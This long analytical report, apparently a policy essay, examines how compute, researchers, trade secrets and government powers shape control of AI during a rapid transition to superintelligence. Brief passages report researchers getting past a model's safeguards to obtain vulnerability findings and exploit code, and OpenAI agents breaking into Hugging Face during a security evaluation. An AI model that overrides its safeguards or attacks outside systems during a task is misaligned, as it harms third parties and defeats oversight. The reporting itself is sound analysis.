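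| Step | Rough time | Done in 6 months? | Done in 18 months? | Done in 10 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install delivered chips | Weeks or months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order new chips | Several months, plus the queue | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Connect power | Months with on-site generators, sometimes years from the grid | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| Build a large data centre | Up to two years at the fastest sites | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
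| Build a chip plant | Three years or more | No | No | Yes |

In a six-month transition period, ownership is therefore close to fixed. A company that owns 10% of the world's chips and buys 20% of all new ones would own only 13.7% after six months. Rivals can still contest the use of existing chips and deliveries already on their way.

In 18 months the same company would reach 17.5%. Most chips in use at the end would be new, but they would come from factories that existed at the start and go mostly to sites where construction had already begun. Rivals would compete for places in TSMC's queue and to finish data centres first. A country without access to TSMC could not make up for that in time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

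No one's current control of compute is safe over ten years. In that time, a rival could build several generations of chip plants and the machines that go into them, unless whoever has control now found a way to block it.

These limits affect the contest for control separately from the race to superintelligence. A data centre started on the first day of a six-month transition does not affect the race, but it may matter a great deal if control stays contested for another two years.

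### Renting, buying and cancelling

Roughly 11 million H100-equivalents were not being used by the five developers at the end of 2025. Anthropic could have doubled its compute by renting about a ninth of them if it had outbid the existing customers. Companies already rent compute from direct competitors. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models.

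By renting, AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows, but only until they use most of that stock. After that, their growth depends on how many chips the factories make. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew, so its share rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of all operational compute by the end of 2025.

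A developer that rents its chips also lacks settled control of them while the cloud company that owns them can take them back. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which makes a sudden loss unlikely in ordinary times. But Google is both one of Anthropic's main suppliers and one of its main rivals. A cloud company that expected superintelligence within six months might prefer to break a contract, use the chips itself and pay damages later, because a court might not rule until the race was over. If it expected a longer contest, it could wait for the contract to end.

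Acquiring a rival gives the buyer only the chips that the rival owns. xAI owned most of the compute it used when SpaceX acquired it. A buyer of Anthropic or OpenAI would get models, staff and rental agreements, but few chips. The cloud companies might also refuse to supply a competitor on the old terms, and a competition review could take longer than a short transition period.

### Moving chips from customers to research

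A developer can change how it uses its chips without asking a supplier. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research (including training new models) and serving customers in 2025, after putting a larger share into research in 2024.

Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, with 40% in research and 60% serving customers. It raises the research share to 80%. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, then

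new pace / old pace = √(800,000 / 400,000) = √2 ≈ 1.41.

In the next six months, the developer makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in eight and a half months. With the exponent of 0.45 in the model that Tadepalli uses, it makes 1.37 times as much progress as it otherwise would have, or about 8.2 months' worth. If its fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, the developer would have to wait about nine months to double its research compute while keeping the old split.

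This would cut the compute available to customers by two thirds. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so the developer could raise prices and recover some of the lost revenue. It would still lose customers to rivals, and it uses those customers' payments to help cover its rent.

Doubling research compute at the start of Gan's path from the Automated Coder to TED-AI shortens it from 18 months to 14.4. If a follower three months behind doubled the share of its compute used for research on reaching the Automated Coder, and the leader changed nothing, the follower would reach TED-AI almost three weeks before the leader. But the leader could make the same change, and the follower would then still be three months behind.

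A developer can also make this shift only once. Raising research's share of its compute from 80% to 100% would speed up research by just 12% and leave the developer with no customers. Google has more room to expand research because DeepMind uses only part of Google's chips. If Google held a quarter of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents and gave them all to DeepMind, DeepMind's compute would grow 2.7-fold. That would be enough to speed up research by about 64% if DeepMind kept devoting the same share of its compute to research. Google would have to take many of those chips from its advertising business and from cloud customers, including Anthropic.

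Outsiders would probably not notice such a shift in compute allocation until its results appeared. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report three things publicly, including compute allocation.

### Export controls and smuggling

American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, so they affect new supplies much more than chips already there. If China had 10% of the world's compute and got no more chips from any source, its share would fall to 6.3% after six months and 2.5% after 18 months. A ban that began at the start of a six-month transition period would take away little compute that China could have used in time, and starting the ban two years earlier would have a much larger effect.

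Smuggling weakens export controls in practice. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The evidence includes indictments, press reports and gaps in trade statistics. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Under the square-root assumption, losing a third of its chips would slow a developer's research by only about 18%.

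Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that, as of April 2026, American rules generally permitted this, apart from restrictions on certain users and uses. For a short contest, this may be the most important gap in the controls and also the easiest to close, because a cloud company can cut off a remote customer in a day, whereas nobody can recall chips already in Chinese data centres.

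### Whether compute decides the contest

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, which seems to conflict with his description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The first statement is about what makes a finished model better. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed more. Cunningham and colleagues give a longer-run example, in which the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on a standard measure of text prediction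 has fallen 700-fold in seven years.

The second statement is about how companies find better algorithms. Since most research compute goes into experiments, a company can spend far more on chips without using more compute to train the models it releases. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money paid for both serving customers and algorithmic progress.

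In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. If that continues, a company with few chips will find it harder to make its own discoveries, though it may still be able to copy other people's.

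Automating research makes chips even more valuable, because they can then replace staff. Cotra's estimate treats the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute for experiments. On that assumption, doubling the number of chips raises the pace 1.41-fold when the researchers are human, because only compute doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the chips also doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so the pace doubles. A rival with a quarter of the leader's chips would do research half as fast as the leader if both had the same number of human researchers, but only a quarter as fast if AI did all the research. The difference between the two cases would be somewhat smaller if AI researchers duplicated each other's work.

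AI-driven research and development still took only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The number of AI workers may grow faster than computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

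A developer with fewer chips can still win if it keeps a large lead in software. A company with half as many chips as its rival can make up the difference with software that is twice as efficient, which takes a 4.6-month lead in algorithms if software improves sixfold a year. By the same arithmetic, the sevenfold difference in compute between the United States and China is worth about 13 months of software progress. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the frontier. National totals are a crude guide to what any one developer has, but the comparison suggests that know-how has crossed borders more easily than chips. Compute is most decisive when rivals have nearly the same algorithms, either because ideas spread quickly or because everyone's AI finds them at about the same time.

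### Dependence on finance

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year by 2026, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that rate. AI developers are also spending more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

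So far investors have been willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. But investors' willingness depends on expected revenue, which could change much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

A funding shock would leave existing chips where they are but change who can afford to use them. A developer might spend $40 billion a year on compute, half of it for research, and rely on investors for $10 billion of the total. If the investors stop paying and the developer can get out of its contracts, it has to give up a quarter of its chips. It will want to keep the chips that serve paying customers, so the whole cut falls on research. Research compute halves, and research slows to 71% of its previous pace. If the developer can't get out of its contracts,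 it may default or have to sell itself.

The chips it gives up go back to the cloud companies, which can rent them to someone else or use them for their own AI. Lenders may also end up with some, because companies have used data centres and chips as collateral for loans. Investors and site developers already own parts of other data centres, such as Meta's planned Hyperion, through joint ventures. A crash would therefore probably concentrate compute among owners with large incomes from other businesses. Google looks well placed, with its own chips and advertising revenue, though a company that had borrowed heavily for new data centres could be in trouble itself. Governments could also buy chips cheaply.

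The effect of a shock depends as much on its timing as on its size. Early in a six-month transition, most of the chips that matter would already be running, so a shock would mainly move them between users. Over 18 months, three quarters of the chips in place at the end would normally be new, so a collapse in orders would slow everyone and leave ownership shares nearly unchanged. Over ten years the industry could recover, but the companies that bought chips during the crash might still own the sites, power connections and reserved factory capacity needed for the next expansion.

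## Researchers, trade secrets and how rivals catch up

A rival that is short of chips can make up part of the difference by learning how the leader builds its models. For now, hiring the leader's researchers is one of the best ways to learn this. As AI takes over the research, more of the knowledge will be in model weights and other files, so rivals will gain more from copying those files and less from hiring researchers.

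### What researchers are worth as AI takes over

When AI automates part of research, the people who do the rest become more valuable, but once it can do all of the work, they barely affect the pace of progress. Suppose a research project has 100 tasks, each of which takes a person a day, and is useless until all 100 are finished. A company has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can run enough AI to do the work of 200,000 people on any task AI can do. It also has plenty of chips for experiments.

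| Tasks AI can do | Projects finished per day | Projects lost if 100 researchers leave | Projects gained by doubling the chips for AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,010 | 1 | 2,000 |

When AI can do 99 of the 100 tasks, people spend all their time on the last one, and each of them contributes 100 times as much as before. Adding AI workers would not help, because people are the bottleneck. Once AI can do the last task too, the company's 1,000 people are part of a workforce of 201,000, so a rival that hired all of them would slow the company by only 0.5%. Losing half of its chips would halve its pace.

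In real research, no single task is clearly the last to be automated. AI will probably do the remaining work badly at first, so the value of human researchers is more likely to decline over months than to collapse in a day. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain in research labour at Anthropic would put the company near the row with 90 tasks, where losing people would still be very damaging.

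The gains go to fewer and fewer people. An engineer who writes excellent code but has little sense of which experiments to run becomes less valuable as soon as AI codes well, while someone with good research taste becomes more valuable until AI has it too. Even after that, a company may still need people it trusts to supervise the AI and guard its weights.

### The contest for people

Few people have trained models at the largest scale, because only a handful of developers can afford to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes this concentration from 2019 on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues run Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play AI companies and the US and Chinese governments. When they designed it, they treated talent as the main source of concentration, because DeepMind's many strong researchers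 made breakthroughs that attracted more strong researchers. Competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic then weakened DeepMind's hold on talent, and by 2024 the game's facilitators considered compute the dominant factor.

This shift is the facilitators' interpretation of the industry, and the games don't test it. The rules combine researchers, data and compute into a single score for research capacity. Players worked hard to raise it. Company teams poached each other's staff, and government teams offered visas to AI researchers.

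AI companies kept competing for people after compute became scarce. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In July Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded largely by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI.

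Expensive chips help explain these sums. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research compute, a researcher whose choice of experiments makes that compute 1% more productive is worth about $200 million a year. A company that expects full automation within two years would be paying for at most two years of such work, but that period might determine which company leads.

Researchers who change employers may use their general skills but not their old employer's secrets, and the line between the two is hard to enforce. Copying files leaves traces, and in August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. But researchers can also take knowledge with them in memory, which leaves no trace, and some of the most useful knowledge is easy to remember. If a company tested 200 changes to its training method and kept ten, a researcher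 who remembered those ten could spare a rival 95% of the experiments, provided the changes also worked with the rival's data and software.

The knowledge a researcher takes to a rival goes out of date faster as progress speeds up. If software improves sixfold a year, the leader's methods three months after the researcher leaves are about 1.6 times as efficient as the ones the researcher knew. At ten times that pace, they would be almost 90 times as efficient. The researcher may also understand less of what the company knows, because AI systems will have made many of the discoveries and people may not have studied them all. Hiring is therefore a strong way to catch up before human-level AI and probably a weak one during a short transition period. If research is slow and people still do part of it, hiring can keep control contested for years.

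### How know-how spreads

Know-how can reach a rival in several other ways. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how each channel works, not measurements.

| Channel | What the rival gets | Rough delay | If the leader keeps its models internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Months | Works while people understand the research |
| Publication | Methods | Months to years | Works only if the leader chooses to publish |
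| Training on the leader's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Weeks to months after release | Stops |
| Open weights | A working model | None after release | Stops |
| Theft of weights | A working model | Days to weeks | Still works |
| Theft of the training recipe | The means to build the model, and help with later ones | Months, for training | Still works |
| Independent discovery | Methods | As long as the research takes | Still works |

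Leading developers publish much less than they used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. It concludes that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

In distillation, a rival sends a developer's model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The rival's model learns to imitate the original without the rival having to learn how the developer made it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can block such accounts, but a determined rival can open new ones.

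Distillation works only on models that the rival can use. If the leader uses each model internally for two months before releasing it, and a rival needs three months to copy it, the rival is five months behind. If the leader waits eight months, the rival is 11 months behind, even though copying still takes three months.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run and modify it, and the developer can't take it back. But a downloaded model is less useful than the knowledge of how to build one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included a full account of the training data. A company that relies on such models can improve them, but it would have to work out much of the method itself to build their successors.

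A rival that steals the leader's model weights can eliminate the lead at once. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gets a research workforce, but only as large as its own chips can run. Suppose that AI does all of the research, that research speed is proportional to compute, and that the thief has a quarter of the leader's chips. Six months after the theft, the thief has made as much progress as the leader made in the first month and a half. It is then four and a half months behind, even if research doesn't accelerate further, and would have to keep stealing to keep up.

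A thief who gets the training recipe instead of the weights still has to train the model, which takes months and a lot of compute, but learns much more about how to build the next one. A recipe is also easier to steal, because its main points might fit in a few documents or in someone's memory, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. This fits Lifland and colleagues' judgement that China could probably steal the recipe for a SAR but only possibly its weights.

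Theft was also one of the most common events in the game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal that research. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the game on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from reaching that AI. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually defected.

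The games are better evidence about motives than about how often theft would succeed. Most games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, but dice and the designers' rules decided whether an attack worked. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

A leader that stops releasing models closes two of the channels through which rivals catch up, and it can close a third by publishing nothing. Rivals are then left with theft, independent discovery and, for a while, hiring. If the transition lasts six months, theft of the weights is the only channel likely to let a distant rival catch up in time. If it lasts several years, rivals have time to discover most methods themselves, so secrecy alone is unlikely to decide who has control.

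### Why falling costs help leaders as well

Followers get some help even if they steal nothing, because the cost of building a given model keeps falling. According to Pilz and colleagues, an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call it the access effect when falling costs let more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect when each developer gets more performance for the same money. The leader benefits from the performance effect too, so by the time a follower can afford the leader's old model, the leader has a better one.

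The decade-long trends given earlier show how large these effects might be. With hardware 1.5 times and algorithms three times better each year, the cost of a given model falls 4.5-fold a year. A follower with a constant budget, a tenth the size of the leader's, could afford today's leading model in about 18 months:

ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years.

The leader won't stand still in that time. If both budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year for both companies, and the follower stays permanently about 11 months behind:

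ln 10 / ln 11.25 ≈ 0.95 years.

If only the leader's budget grows, the follower's lag increases by four and a half months every year. If both budgets grow equally fast but the follower gets no new algorithms, its lag increases by about five and a half months every year. On these figures, cutting the follower off from all new algorithms would hurt it slightly more than freezing its budget. In practice, the follower would find some algorithms itself, so cutting it off from the leader's would hurt it less than this.

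Pilz and colleagues say that followers do catch up completely on tasks with a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders almost no advantage. But in a contest such as financial trading, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a marginally better model can take most of the rewards. AI research may have no ceiling until well after superintelligence.

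Later evidence broadly supports this picture. Open models have repeatedly matched older closed ones, while the best closed models have kept improving. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip and AI industries, combined four tests and found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, well over a year after its release, and with GPT-4o in December 2024, after about seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

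Followers also concentrate on their weaknesses. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied public rankings based on which models' answers people preferred. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, and more of them came close to the top over time, though each kept some strengths of its own. In the researchers' theory, such convergence can happen when extra investment brings the leader diminishing gains. If AI-driven research made those gains grow instead, the convergence could reverse.

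### The gaps in late 2026

On general benchmarks, the best open model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

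The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so its size depends on when someone measures it. Comparing models on the day their weights became public avoids this.

| Open model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
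| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These five releases, from 2024 to 2026, show no clear trend. The average gap on Epoch AI's index since January 2026 is similar, at four months. Mozilla, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can do, estimates the gap at 4.4 months and finds that open models are improving faster. The task length they can handle has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the task length for closed models doubled every 131 days, as METR's longer-term trend suggests, catching up would take nearly three years.

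The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds a slightly smaller gap in its own tests. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and finds that the estimate has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks that models try to break into.

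A few months can make a very large difference in ability. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

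Most estimates of China's overall lag are longer than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but its list of models ends in December 2025. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

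The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement, because open models, many of them Chinese, do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. The most recent measurement of the gap for released models is three months, but the gap in overall ability is probably longer. The measurement also leaves out unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

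## What governments and courts can do during the period

A government can change who controls compute or know-how through law alone, because developers, their staff and their data centres all fall under some country's jurisdiction. How much it can do before superintelligence arrives depends mainly on which powers it already has. An official can issue an order under existing powers in a day, but a new licensing law could take longer to pass than the transition period lasts.

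### The June 2026 restrictions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer within hours.

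According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) put the number at more than 100, including government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable for 19, which some accounts round up to 20.

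The dispute began when researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised to give the government wider early access to future models and provide computing power for testing them.

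The Commerce Department could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no review by other departments was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

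The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a model a question never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that the developer has "released" the technology to them. The order also covered nearly all foreigners, while the regulation that the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries. An emergency order can achieve its purpose before a judge has time to rule on it. A legal technology company sued over this one on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

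The order restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Restricting customer access does little to slow a developer's research, and may even free chips for it. The ban on foreign employees could slow research more, because such a ban can remove part of a company's research staff overnight. A similar order that stopped all of a leader's research for 18 days would erase a fifth of a three-month lead over any rival it did not cover.

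A government can sometimes get a developer to delay a release just by asking. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. But the scheme covers only models that are going to be released, so a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own research.

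### Which powers work in time

The times in this table are rough judgements based on the cases discussed here, counted from the day a government decides to act.

| Power | Time to take effect | In 6 months | In 18 months | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Hours or days | Works | Works unless a court stops it | Probably needs a new law behind it |
| Request to delay a release | Days | Works if companies fear an order | Works if companies fear an order | A formal rule probably replaces it |
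| Ending government purchases | Days or weeks | Works, with little effect on research | Can cut a company's income | Can shape the industry |
| Investigation | Months | Produces information | May produce a settlement | Can lead to lasting obligations |
| Lawsuit, including antitrust | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | Temporary order at most | Usually a temporary order at most | Final judgment |
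| Licensing | Days if the system exists, years if not | Only with an existing system | Only if preparations are well advanced | Works |
| Legislation | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Only in an emergency | Sometimes | Works |
| Nationalisation | Days to take legal control, much longer to run the company well | Legal control | Perhaps working control | Works |

Government purchasing decisions take effect quickly but have limited reach. The Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic earlier in 2026 and tried to label it a "supply chain risk", a step that Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court and had kept releasing frontier models.

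Regulators and prosecutors need months to start. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened a probe in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The complaint came four months after the attack, which is quick by legal standards but is two thirds of a six-month transition period.

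A judge can issue a temporary order within days or weeks, but final decisions in large cases take far longer. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. A case filed at the start of an 18-month transition would therefore probably end after superintelligence arrived, though it could still affect the contest over control if that contest outlasted the transition.

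Legislatures vary more in speed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If there is no further delay, the first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The amendment took only about eight months. Lawmakers can act much faster in an emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But everyone had seen those attacks, and the start of an intelligence explosion might be visible only inside one company.

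Licensing is fast only if the law and the regulator already exist. A regulator with staff, standards and the power to refuse a licence could stop a training run in days. Otherwise, a government would first have to pass a law, set up the agency and hire people who understand the models. In June, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create such a system, with clear standards, if the government means to switch frontier models on and off.

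Governments can also take formal control of companies quickly. President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the US steel industry in April 1952, and the mills kept running under their own managers. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later. An AI developer would be harder to run against its staff's wishes than a steel mill, because the staff could resign and take much of the company's know-how with them. Once AI did all the research, the government would need fewer of them, so nationalisation might get easier during the transition period.

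### Agreements to slow down

Developers might prefer to slow down together, since one that slows down alone risks losing its lead. US antitrust law makes this difficult because it prohibits competitors from agreeing on a restraint that unreasonably harms competition, though each may reach the same decision separately.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that a coordinated slowdown gives customers less for their money, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't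 object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

The lawsuit will depend largely on whether the companies made an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything, though courts can infer an agreement from what companies do. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That is weak evidence of a private deal, because the employees asked for government support in the same statement. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to restrict price competition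 to protect public safety.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that the request for an antitrust waiver was in a footnote. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust action could deter developers from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing.

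For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts about agreements between AI developers. The panel includes former enforcers from seven administrations. Most who replied opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance can come quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC aimed to answer companies' questions about joint health projects within seven days. But guidance only indicates what regulators intend to do, so private plaintiffs could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. An exemption could block such suits but would need an act of Congress.

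Antitrust law can affect even a six-month transition period. No case would finish in that time, but the threat of damages may stop developers from agreeing with each other to slow down. A government could avoid this problem by ordering every developer to slow down, since companies that obey the same order have not made a private agreement.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare for an intelligence explosion in advance, because during one, AI would progress faster than normal policymaking. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Governments could build them now and activate them only if evidence showed they were needed, which partly addresses the objection that an explosion may never happen.

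Their most urgent proposal is for governments to find out how far AI research has been automated. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. These figures would help show whether progress was about to accelerate. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to a voluntary version, in which outside evaluators would get much the same access as employees.

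Governments need to be able to act on the information they receive, so Chan and colleagues want them to develop ways to limit how fast developers scale up automated research, and to work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. They also propose emergency plans for a loss of control over AI, and tools for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. Building and testing such tools could easily take longer than six months.

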